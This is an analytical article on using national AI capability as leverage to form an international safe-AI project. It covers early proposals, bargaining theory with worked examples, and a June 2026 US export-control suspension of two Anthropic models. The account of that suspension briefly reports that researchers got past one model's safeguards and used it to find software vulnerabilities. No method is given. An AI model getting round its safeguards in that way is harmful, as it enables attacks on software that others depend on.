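# Domestic AI capability as leverage for an international safe-AI project

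## What the proposal is and where it comes from

Using domestic AI capability as leverage for an international safe-AI project is an AI governance strategy in which a state builds strong AI capabilities of its own, then uses them to persuade other states to join a shared project that develops advanced AI safely. The other states would also be persuaded to help fund the project and accept limits within it. Parts of the idea have circulated since at least 2023.

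The strategy responds to the fact that a handful of companies in the United States and China build the most advanced AI systems, while the risks reach every country. *Capability club*, a February 2026 commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, put the two countries' share of the world's supercomputing capacity at around 90%. It counted 73 cutting-edge models from them in 2024, compared with 13 from the rest of the world. Other governments have little say over how companies develop such systems unless they hold something that others value. The American and Chinese governments have a great deal to offer, but less reason than other governments to offer it.

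Taken apart, the strategy is a chain of five claims:

1. A state can build substantial AI capability at home.
2. Other states want that capability, or fear being without it.
3. The state can trade on that wish or fear to found a joint project.
4. The joint project is safer than whatever it replaces.
5. The safety research that the state did at home becomes the common property of the members.

The claims are less likely to all be true than any one of them is. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all of them together about a one in three chance. The last claim could come true without the others, though, because a national laboratory can publish its safety research whether or not a joint project follows. And a state that builds quickly at home may alarm its rivals into building faster, in which case success at the first step would make the fourth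 less likely.

### Terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Legislators need a more exact definition, and California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Compute, the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models, is easier to measure than capability, but a fixed threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note with a draft treaty attached, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^27, and lets the project change it.

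"Middle power" is a contested term in international relations, but in writing on AI it usually means a state with real economic or technical weight that is neither the United States nor China. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* gives much of Europe, Japan, India and Canada as examples. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) use a sharper test, requiring that no developer headquartered in the jurisdiction had trained a model at or above the Californian compute threshold by 30 July 2026. France and Canada are their boundary cases, because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models whose estimated compute falls below that threshold. Middle powers must all govern models from companies they "cannot license or tax".

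"Safe actor" is a descriptive phrase, not an established term, for an AI developer that builds the most advanced systems only under strong safety limits and has enough capability to affect what others do. Both conditions are needed because a small laboratory with excellent rules changes nobody's behaviour, and a large developer without limits is the problem the strategy is meant to solve. The conditions also conflict, since testing and security take time and money that a less careful rival can spend on capability. The leading developers are private companies, so a state that wants to use their capability in bargaining first needs some control over them.

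An international project is a joint undertaking by several states to develop or study advanced AI. Forethought uses a narrower definition, a project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) that several governments sponsor and meaningfully oversee. By AGI it means systems that do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Others have in mind a research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, but they don't all mean the same thing by this. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found numerous overlapping and competing descriptions of a "CERN for AI" and sorted them into five concepts.

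A project builds AI itself, whereas a regulator checks what others build and a treaty can forbid building. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives each of these three functions to a separate institution. An international agency would monitor national rules, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. An agreement on chips would deny advanced ones to any state without certified rules. A partnership between the United States and its allies would carry out the frontier training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) instead proposes that nobody build. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence, including their own, and each would keep independent means of checking on the other.

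The difference matters for bargaining because a leading state gives up its capability under a prohibition but contributes it to a joint project. Actual designs mix the two. In Forethought's proposal, for example, members would ban frontier training outside their joint project.

### Two proposals from 2023

Samuel Hammond made an early American case in Politico in May 2023 and expanded on it a week later in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). Hammond wanted officials to compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind into a joint venture with the government, under the Department of Energy or another civilian agency. The companies would disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety protocols and work together on safety research. The government would build data centres disconnected from outside networks, open testbeds to academic researchers,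 and run a platform for training models for government use.

He sorted research into three tiers, modelled on those for biological laboratories. Work that extended existing models could go ahead freely. Developers of models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, would have to disclose their plans, accept outside audits and keep their models' weights (the learned numbers that make them work) to themselves. The riskiest training runs could take place only in the secured government centres.

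Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had endorsed a version of such tiers with an "IAEA for AI" to enforce them. Hammond replied that it made sense to develop the framework in the United States first, because the country led the field. The impetus for the IAEA had come from the Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, an American plan for the international control of atomic energy that had grown out of the Manhattan Project.

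This reasoning about sequence assumes that nobody can write good rules for systems that nobody understands, and that companies train only models they expect to be profitable. Hammond therefore wanted the state to train models well beyond the commercial frontier, including dangerous ones, to learn what they do years before companies build them. He conceded that such a training run might go further than intended and produce superintelligence. He preferred to find that out under controlled conditions, where a bad result could also provide solid grounds for shutting the whole enterprise down.

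The nuclear precedent is better evidence that American capability came before an international agency than that it led to one. The IAEA opened only in 1957, when the Soviet Union and Britain already had their own bombs, so the American monopoly that backed the 1946 report was gone. Hammond also doesn't explain why foreign governments would adopt an American framework, beyond assuming that the American lead would make them do so.

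Hammond's figures are also dated. He compared GPT-4's training cost, at most $200 million, with the Manhattan Project's $24 billion in present-day money, and thought several billion dollars would be enough to push known methods to their limit. In January 2026, Forethought expected the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if trends held. The "Manhattan Project" label has since changed meaning. Hammond used it for a safety programme, though one that would still have built very powerful models. In November 2024 a congressional commission proposed a Manhattan-style push to reach superintelligence ahead of rivals, as Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) recounts. By March 2025 the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety were warning that this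 approach could backfire, according to Nolan's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025).

The British counterpart was published by Tony Blair's institute on 13 June 2023. *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023) called for a national laboratory, provisionally named Sentinel, to "test, understand and control" advanced AI. Blair had been a Labour prime minister and William Hague a Conservative leader. They argued that competition keeps companies from putting safety first, and that a government cannot regulate what it cannot understand or predict, so the state needed its own researchers who could talk to OpenAI and DeepMind on equal terms. Sentinel was to stay close to the frontier to assess it, but advance it only if safety improved too. Within five years it was to become the research arm of an international regulator, which makes it part project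 and part regulator.

The report recommends that Britain launch the laboratory at once and invite other countries to join, without waiting for their agreement. The inducement would be shared knowledge and staff. Britain would charge members no premium and would promise not to use membership as leverage in other negotiations, as had happened to Britain and Switzerland with Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme. Sentinel would still rely on leverage in the broad sense of changing another state's choice by offering, withholding or building something it cares about, but almost entirely by offering. The report is firmer with companies, which might have to pass Sentinel's tests before they could sell their most capable models to member governments. It says Britain would gain "a seat at the table" from the project.

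The proposal's weak point was its first step, building AI capability in Britain. Blair and Hague themselves named growing compute as the main driver of progress at the frontier. They estimated that in 2026 the British state would have only about as much compute as GPT-4's training used in 2022, spread over many uses. They asked for ten times as many AI chips as the government's review had proposed. They also thought it better not to fund Sentinel at all than to fund it below a globally relevant level, and gave DeepMind's earlier budget of roughly £1 billion a year as a benchmark.

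Two years later, the institute's own director of science and technology policy, Jakob Mökander, said Britain had a slim chance of competing with the United States and China in AI development and recommended leading in adoption, according to Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK’s ‘superpower’ ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute*. The testing half of the idea has been more successful. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) report in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that Britain's AI Security Institute was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models.

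### Leader and follower

Hammond wrote for the state leading in AI, while Blair and Hague wrote for one some way behind, and pursuing the strategy is different in each position. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) makes the related point that how much a state gains by signing a treaty may depend sensitively on the capability gap between the leader and the next state.

A country that leads in AI already has what others want, but it has less reason to join an international project because it can carry on alone if no agreement is reached. To attract the United States, Forethought suggests giving it 52% of the votes and half of the data centres. In exchange, the United States would accept that the gravest decisions need a two-thirds majority and the consent of two-thirds of the founding members. Even on those terms, according to Forethought's note, allies might have to apply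 pressure, which could range from withholding chipmaking equipment to starting a rival programme, an "Airbus for AGI".

Countries behind the AI frontier have ample motive to build their own capability. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading frontier model, for reasons of domestic cybersecurity. Allies also lost access, a side effect that Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, believes the US government had not seriously considered (Leicht 2026). His paper, *The Moonshot*, sets out the argument that if frontier AI proves decisive and America stays unreliable, a country needs its own frontier system at almost any price. Leicht himself criticizes that conclusion because he doubts the premises, though he finds that the evidence for them is mounting. In an interview with Tom Reed, he estimated that such a system would cost a group of allied democracies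 about $500 billion over four years. Chatham House describes a cheaper route, in which a middle power gains influence by making itself indispensable in one segment of the AI supply chain.

Followers may also have to take the steps in another order. On 2 December 2026 France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit laboratory that is to draw on pooled public computing and that other states may join. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports €800 million in initial commitments from private partners over five years, partly in kind, and a plan still under study for 100 million hours of processor time a year, equivalent to about 11,000 processors running around the clock. These states are founding a joint project to acquire capability, which is the reverse of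 the order in the chain. The laboratory's first themes are models of the physical world, simulation and tools for science, so it doesn't directly test whether followers can catch up with the leading chatbots and agents.

### What has to be settled

The proposal can work only if a state can reach a useful level of AI capability at a cost it can bear, and can direct the companies that have that capability. Whether other governments care enough about access depends on what they would lose without it. If a cheap or open model does nearly the same work, they may lose very little.

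The bargain raises the questions of why a leader would share control when it could sell access and keep the rest, and why a follower's partners would accept limits from a state that still depends on foreign models.

The claim that a joint project would be safer can only be tested against a specific alternative. Forethought expects a joint project to reduce racing but concentrate power, compared with regulated private companies. Compared with a purely American government project, it expects more checks on any one country, but also more bureaucracy and secrets that are harder to keep. The note tentatively favours a joint project, and its author says they are not confident.

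Some of what a laboratory learns about making models safe may also help others make them more capable, or may be useful only to people with access to the models concerned. Either would limit what the project's members can share. The hardest question is whether a state can build enough capability to be worth joining before doing so sets off the race the project was supposed to prevent.

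## How AI capability becomes bargaining power

A state with AI capability can change another government's decision by offering access to its systems, withholding that access, going ahead alone, or using its expertise to shape the rules under discussion. A leading state can do all of these. A middle power has less access to offer, so it depends more on its expertise and on the threat of building its own systems.

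### Four channels

The simplest channel is an offer of access, in which a state whose companies build the best models lets a partner use them if it accepts safety rules. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a post about what the United States could trade for agreements on AI, gives the example of allies that receive monitored access to private frontier models and in return act at home against the spread of weaponised AI. The leader could adjust the offer by sharing a narrow model for health care instead of a general one, or a model up to three generations old. It could also filter the answers, slow the service down or cap the number of copies running at once. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) discusses the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which rests on a comparable exchange, as a model for AI. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, while the nuclear powers agree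 to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful technology with states that comply with inspections.

The partner has to believe that the access is worth having and that it will last. Access to a model that anyone can buy by subscription gives the leader little leverage. Lasting access is harder to promise, because a leader that runs the model in its own data centres can cut the partner off at any time. That control benefits the leader, but a sensible partner will concede less for access it could lose. If the leader hands over the model's weights instead, the partner no longer needs to trust it, but the leader has nothing left to withhold. A promise of access is a little easier to believe when the leader profits from keeping it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites the suggestion that leading states may want to share AI technology to increase their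 share of the world market.

Threatening to withhold access works because the target fears losing it. The threat is credible if carrying it out would hurt the target much more than the state making it, and if the target has no good substitute. Cutting off a customer costs revenue and gives the customer a reason to build its own systems or buy them elsewhere. Allies could have done nothing to keep Fable 5 in June 2026, but a standing rule that states outside an agreement lose access would let them choose whether to join. *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that restricting access to AI models may undermine the safety that governments hope to protect. A government that has lost access could well turn to systems that nobody monitors.

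If a state can go ahead alone, other states cannot stop it by refusing to join. In *Ruling the world*, Gruber (2000) asked why states stay in international arrangements that leave them worse off, with European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement as cases. Gruber's answer is that some members have "go-it-alone power", meaning that they would keep benefiting even if their partners left. The partners can only choose whether to be inside the arrangement, because leaving would not bring back the situation before it existed.

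Announcing that it intends to go it alone isn't enough to give a state bargaining power. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon used a simple bargaining model to show that the other side learns nothing from an announcement that requires no sacrifice, because a state would say whatever got it the best terms. The other side learns more from actions that do require a sacrifice, and Fearon's examples include building weapons and mobilising troops. The equivalent in AI would be money already spent on data centres and staff.

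A follower can use this channel too, if the leader would prefer it not to build. Volpe's *Atomic Leverage* (2017) found that states seeking concessions from Washington had a "sweet spot" between too little and too much nuclear latency, the technical capacity to build a bomb. A state with hardly any capacity cannot threaten to build one. According to New Books Network's summary of Volpe's later book, *Leveraging Latency*, a state that has nearly finished finds it hard to promise that it will stop. Concessions to a state that won't stop are pointless. In an interview with the NPS Foundation, Volpe named Japan, North Korea and Iran among the countries that had used nuclear latency as a diplomatic lever. AI has no agreed equivalent of the almost-finished bomb, so a government would struggle to find the sweet spot. But the conflict between a convincing threat and a convincing promise of restraint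 probably applies to AI too.

Expertise gives a state influence over what the parties discuss and how they measure compliance. It also brings formal power on the IAEA's board. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) reports that states with advanced atomic technology have 13 guaranteed seats, that the General Conference elects the other 22 members, and that the board can refer suspected violations to the UN Security Council. A state can also gain influence without a seat by sharing ways to handle the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that other states would likely adopt these methods, and that sharing them would signal that the state wants to avoid a race.

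Other governments will follow an expert state only if they can check its results and don't have equally good experts of their own. The state will also find it difficult to lead through expertise while withholding safety methods as leverage, because it can no longer trade a method for anything once it has published it.

### Dividing the gains

Whichever channel a state uses, it ends up bargaining over what cooperation produces. The surplus is the amount by which the joint result exceeds what the parties would get separately. If two parties bargain with equal weight, each gets its outside option, meaning what it would have without an agreement, plus half the surplus:

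*share = own outside option + ½ × (joint value − both outside options)*

John Nash derived this result in 1950 from a few conditions that a reasonable division should satisfy. His solution picks the division that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. When the gains add up to a fixed total, that product is largest if the gains are equal. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, notes that Ariel Rubinstein justified the same even split in a different way in 1982.

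Suppose a joint AI project would be worth 100 in some common unit, while the leader could get 60 alone and a coalition of followers could get 20. The joint project then creates a surplus of 20. If the two sides split this surplus equally, the leader gets 70 and the coalition gets 30. The coalition then builds AI capability that raises what it could get alone to 35. The surplus shrinks to 5, and an equal split now gives the leader 62.5 and the coalition 37.5. The coalition has gained 7.5, all of it from the leader's share. If it spent 10 on building the capability, it would need another 2.5 in benefits besides leverage to break even.

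| Situation | Leader alone | Coalition alone | Surplus | Leader's share | Coalition's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 20 | 20 | 70 | 30 |
| Coalition builds capability | 60 | 35 | 5 | 62.5 | 37.5 |
| Coalition builds more | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Leader is further ahead | 75 | 20 | 5 | 77.5 | 22.5 |

Once the coalition can get more than 40 alone, no deal is possible, because the two sides do better apart. A higher outside option therefore gets a side a larger share of any agreement, but it also gives both sides less reason to sign. In the example, the leader's gain from cooperating falls from 10 to 2.5, and a modest drawback, such as the risk of leaks from a shared laboratory, could then lead it to refuse. A leader that is very far ahead has little to gain from sharing from the start, whatever the coalition does. Muthoo's *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining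 Theory* (2000) describes a similar danger in marriage. Spouses who improve their prospects outside the marriage get better terms within it, but if both do so, both may be better off divorcing.

The programme could still be worth its cost for other reasons. Talks may fail whatever the coalition does, and the programme would then leave it with 35 instead of 20. On these figures, the programme is worthwhile if the coalition puts the chance of failure above one in three. The kind of capability also matters. Suppose the coalition builds something that the leader lacks, so that the joint project becomes worth 115. The surplus then returns to 20, the leader still gets 70, and the coalition gets 45, a gain of 15 for a cost of 10.

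Equal bargaining weight is also an assumption. According to Muthoo, a party takes more of the surplus if it is more patient or less averse to risk. If the leader took three-quarters of the surplus, the coalition would begin with 25 and end with 36.25, a gain of 11.25, and the programme would be just about worthwhile. A weak negotiator benefits more from a better fallback because it was getting little of the surplus to begin with.

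Muthoo also gives a reason to think that even 7.5 is too high. A seller who would accept £60,000 for a house gains nothing from a rival offer of £59,000, because the buyer knows she won't take it. An outside option affects the price only when it is better than the deal the bargainer would otherwise get. On that principle, equal bargainers in the AI example would start from 50 each. The leader can get 60 alone, so the coalition has to concede 60 and keeps 40. The programme raises the coalition's own outside option from 20 to 35, but that is still worse than 40, so the coalition gains nothing from it.

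Which rule fits depends partly on how talks end. Nash's formula suits talks that an outside event might break off, leaving each side with its fallback. It also suits talks during which each side keeps benefiting from its own resources. AI negotiations have both features, since an election or a technical breakthrough could end them and all the parties would keep using their own systems in the meantime. For a coalition that bargains on equal terms, the gain is probably between zero and 7.5.

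### Safety, third parties and secrets

Everyone benefits if the most dangerous systems are never built, so safety can't be divided like money, which is how the two-party calculation treats the joint value. If the expected accidents from a race would leave each side worse off by another 10, the outside options fall to 50 and 10 and the surplus doubles to 40, but the division is still 70 and 30. A shared danger gives both sides more reason to sign without changing how they divide the value.

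If only the coalition believes in the danger, its outside option falls to 10 while the leader's stays at 60, so the leader gets 75 and the coalition gets 25. The side that worries more about safety gets worse terms, which is a drawback for a strategy meant for safe actors. The project also has a free-rider problem, because a country that stays out would share in the protection without paying for the project or accepting its limits.

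Adding more parties makes prediction harder. Nash's conditions extend to any number of parties, but Rasmusen points out that there is no standard model of how more than two actually bargain. A coalition of followers consists of several governments, so the leader can offer one of them a separate deal. The followers can also approach a second leader. Either move changes the outside options that the formula takes as given.

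Governments also don't know how much each other's outside options are worth. If the coalition has quietly raised its outside option to 35 while the leader still believes it is 20, the leader will offer 30 and the coalition will refuse, although anything between 35 and 40 would have suited both. The coalition could tell the leader the true value, but the leader knows it has a reason to exaggerate. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post that applies Fearon's argument to AI, says the problem is worse than with conventional weapons. Satellites can help estimate the size of a data centre, but they can't show which algorithms run inside it, and developers may keep their best models internal for longer. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also includes this kind of uncertainty in its formal race model.

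### Promises made before power shifts

A joint project would run for years while its members' positions changed. Fearon's account of commitment problems deals with this. Two states may both know of a bargain that is better than fighting and still fail to reach it, because no higher authority can hold either of them to its word. In Fearon's model of preventive war, a rising state has a probability *p₁* of winning a war now and a higher probability *p₂* later. Once stronger, it will demand more, and it cannot credibly promise otherwise. The declining state does better by attacking now if

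*δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²*

where *c* is its cost of fighting and *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, is how much it values each period relative to the one before. Take *p₁* = 0.5, *p₂* = 0.8, *δ* = 0.9 and *c* = 1, with a disputed prize worth 1 in every period. Attacking is then worth 4 to the declining state. The most generous peace available, in which it gets the whole prize now and faces the stronger state's demands later, is worth only 1.9. It attacks because of the peace it would otherwise have to accept, even if it never expects an invasion.

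Governments might refuse to join an AI project for the same reason. In the earlier example of a 70–30 division, suppose the leader requires the coalition to close its own AI programme. A year later, the leader could get 76 without a deal, while the coalition, having closed its programme, could get only 10. If the leader then renegotiates, the division becomes 83 and 17, which leaves the coalition with less than the 20 it would have had by never joining. If the coalition foresees this, it will reject the original offer of 30, even though both sides would have preferred that division to no deal.

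Fearon also considers bargaining over things that are themselves sources of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, largely because it expected Stalin to use the advantage to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Model weights and chips are like those islands because whoever receives them will be stronger at the next negotiation. Powell (2006) showed that bargaining over sources of power and preventive war involve the same basic mechanism.

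The LessWrong post considers the extreme case, in which one country alone develops superintelligence. Its author thinks it more than 50% likely that this country would then gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that no one else could constrain it or punish it for breaking a treaty. This is a personal estimate, not based on a model. But other governments don't need to accept the figure to become cautious, because even a moderate chance that the leader could abandon its promises makes those promises less valuable.

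Fearon's theory also suggests a remedy. A rising state may benefit from giving away some of its new strength, because that makes its restraint believable. Fearon interprets the old European practice of territorial "compensation" this way. The remedy works best when the parties can divide power into small pieces and trade it gradually. *Sharing the AI Windfall* likewise suggests small, reversible steps. For example, China would halt part of its frontier work without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke the agreement. The parties could also place valuable assets in escrow. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, models a pact in which a leader shares some discoveries with a laggard that gives up one dangerous line of work. The pact is self-enforcing only for certain sizes of the gap between them. None of these arrangements would restrain a leader that could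 break any promise with almost no consequences for itself.

### Why safety terms cost less than equal control

*Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit-sharing, which gives partners gains that don't significantly change relative power, from power-sharing, which does. Money, medical technology and monitored access to models count as benefits. Unmonitored access to the best models and a seat with a real say over their release count as power. According to the post, the line is fuzzy because a large enough irrevocable payment also makes the recipient stronger.

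The worked example shows why a follower might get safety terms but not equal control. An even division of the 100 would give the leader 50, but it can get 60 by staying out. Suppose the coalition wants every model tested before release. The delays would leave the leader worse off by 3, while the testing would be worth 6 to the coalition. If the coalition offers 4 in market access or money, both sides gain. The leader may even want the testing for its own protection, if its partners accept the same rule. Under equal control, however, it could lose votes on unforeseen questions, possibly including whether it can leave.

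However, how much the leader gives up depends on the safety term. Reporting accidents is a small concession, whereas pausing training runs could lose it the lead if a rival outside the agreement keeps going. Partners will also doubt a safety rule that the leader can drop when it becomes inconvenient. They may ask for inspectors or a veto to back it up, and a veto would give them a share of power. The leader therefore gives up the least when partners can check compliance without also gaining control over the models.

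What a state must be offered also depends on what it gives up. *Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that the United States may have to share power as well as benefits with a state that abandons its own advanced AI programme. Its example is China, which would otherwise worry that the United States could break the deal, keep the technology and leave China with nothing. Most middle powers have no frontier programme to abandon, so benefits alone may be enough to persuade them to join. Leading states do sometimes share power with an ally, as the United States did in its 1958 nuclear agreement with Britain, but by then Britain had its own weapons programme.

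### The threat to switch suppliers

The governments and companies of middle powers are valuable customers. Anirudh Suri, an investor and author, argues in the Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* that they could turn this into leverage by acting together. A bloc such as India, France and Japan would pool researchers, funding and computing power until it could plausibly change suppliers. If the United States threatened to restrict its models or chips, the bloc could move to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, or to European chips based on RISC-V, an open standard for processor design. The superpowers would have to offer better terms to keep the bloc's business. The bloc could also make access to its markets conditional on local data centres, shared model weights and training for its engineers.

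The argument is right that a bloc gains leverage from having more members. Open-weight models also have one advantage as a fallback, because a foreign government cannot switch off a copy that someone has already downloaded. But a threat to switch works only if the bloc would be better off switching than accepting the current offer. That is plausible for translation or office work, where an open model may be good enough, but much less plausible for defending networks against attackers who use the best available systems. Processor designs are an even weaker fallback, since a design standard doesn't by itself supply factories or large numbers of advanced AI chips.

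Other advocates of middle-power influence make a threat to give up frontier access sound even less likely to be carried out. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for funding proposals from autumn 2026, says that in a world where AI does most cognitive work, countries will need reliable frontier access to have a relevant economy, a functioning security apparatus and sovereignty. If governments believe that, their suppliers won't expect them to give up access. Astralis puts more weight on what middle powers contribute themselves, such as their role in the chip supply chain.

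Suri concedes that no middle power can succeed alone and that members of a bloc would be tempted to make separate deals, as they were over tariffs. The article cites no government that has won better AI terms by threatening to switch. Governments also don't fully control the decision to switch, because private companies choose most of their own software and would bear much of the cost of changing it.

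A bloc could make its threat more believable by making it harder for itself to back down. Muthoo's analysis of commitment tactics suggests that a government can hold out for more if breaking its public promises to voters would hurt it. Signed contracts with a second supplier, or procurement rules that require one, would have a similar effect. But the tactic can backfire if the American government has told its voters that it will never share control and the bloc has promised never to accept dependence, because both may then find it too damaging to back down.

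A believable threat is most useful for securing continued supply and the right to test the models that a country buys. An American company that fears losing customers can cut its prices or build a data centre in India, but it cannot commit the US government to an international project. And if the bloc's aim is safer AI, moving its users to open-weight models would be a poor way to pursue it, because nobody can recall those models if they turn out to be dangerous.

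## Which AI assets give leverage, and who holds them

Few AI assets are both hard for other states to replace and easy for their holder to withhold without hurting itself. American companies have the best models and most of the computing capacity, while allied countries make much of the equipment and memory that American chips depend on. Researchers, energy and customers exist in many more places, which makes them useful to a joint project but hard to use as leverage.

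### Frontier models

Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a list of notable models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that, by the South Korean science ministry's count, 59 of the listed models from 2025 were American, 35 were Chinese and eight were South Korean. South Korea has less leverage than the count suggests, because Brookings doesn't consider the Korean models a match for the best American and Chinese ones, and few governments would make concessions for a second-rank model.

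A lead in models can also be short. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding software flaws, but in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) the company expected many competitors to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. A government that threatens to withhold such a model therefore has leverage for about a year, unless its companies keep producing better ones. Near-frontier Chinese open-weight models, which cost very little to obtain, are already a substitute for routine work. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes the American opportunity to shape how frontier AI spreads as narrow and probably shrinking.

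The holder of these assets is also usually a company. Segal points out in *The AI Balance of Power* that private laboratories have most of the knowledge of models' strengths and weaknesses, as well as the ability to build new models. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could still tell these companies what to do.

### The June 2026 cut-off

In early April Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. On 2 June it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and health care, in over 15 countries. A week later it released two newer models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which had fewer, went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

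On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. The company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities.

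The legal instrument was a Commerce Department letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog classifies it as an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds for the letter: a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on licences for specific exports. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The official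 in charge of export controls later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

The government treated OpenAI less formally. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) write in the Carnegie paper *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that it barred the company from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes a request, which the company followed by starting with a small group of trusted partners. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the group at around 20 organisations, all approved by the government. OpenAI said that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

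On 26 June the Commerce Department let "certain trusted partners", all American organisations, use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for future models too, according to the Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic also promised government testers early access to important new models and significant computing capacity.

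The US government thus obtained security commitments from a leading developer in 18 days, without new legislation. This is good evidence that a state can direct the AI companies it hosts, at least for a short time. A request may be enough. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) reports that Planet Labs, an American satellite imaging company, withheld pictures of Iran because the White House asked it to. The government's legal power over models is less secure, because nobody has settled whether an American company exports anything when its model answers a prompt from abroad.

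The episode is much weaker evidence of leverage over other states, because the government demanded nothing from them. Organisations abroad also lost less than the Carnegie paper's phrase "all foreign access to Mythos" suggests. The order named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, which would include the Mythos Preview that it had extended on 2 June. In the company's own tests, weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities that had worried the government. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is right, the order withheld a capability that foreigners could get elsewhere, while interrupting service to American customers.

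### Computing capacity

In October 2025, American firms controlled nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity, while China had 15% and Europe had 5%. These figures come from *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site that argues for a multinational partnership. Capacity takes longer to replace than a model because it requires chips, buildings, power and a lot of money. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI.

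Europe's progress shows how slow catching up can be. The European Union announced a programme of AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres, in February 2025, but did not open the tender until 30 July 2026. The EU is offering up to €10 billion of public money for up to seven sites and hopes to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. The post on the OECD's site forecast that five of them would be delivering more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, which now looks optimistic.

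A state that owns a data centre may still depend on the supplier of its chips. Noetra, a Japanese industrial AI project, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which exposes it to American export rules. Leicht thinks the United States could very easily withhold chips from an allied project, because one American firm dominates the supply and enough American buyers would take the stock. Withholding them would therefore lose Nvidia few sales as long as chips are scarce. Nvidia, however, wants many customers in many countries, and it has more influence with the current administration than Anthropic does. In 2025 the American government required a licence for sales of one model of Nvidia chip to China and later reversed the decision.

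### Chip-making chokepoints

The strongest assets outside the United States and China are in chip production. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply inputs including lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon), optics, wafers and high-bandwidth memory. New suppliers would take a long time to match them. The Carnegie paper traces Taiwan's current strength in semiconductors to investments in the early 1980s.

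The suppliers' home countries would struggle to withhold these goods without losing more than the target. They buy American processors, models and cloud services, and American rules already cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies produce with American technology. Washington could also retaliate in trade or defence. Brookings therefore advises against using these positions to apply pressure and would prefer both sides to treat their mutual dependence as a reason for restraint.

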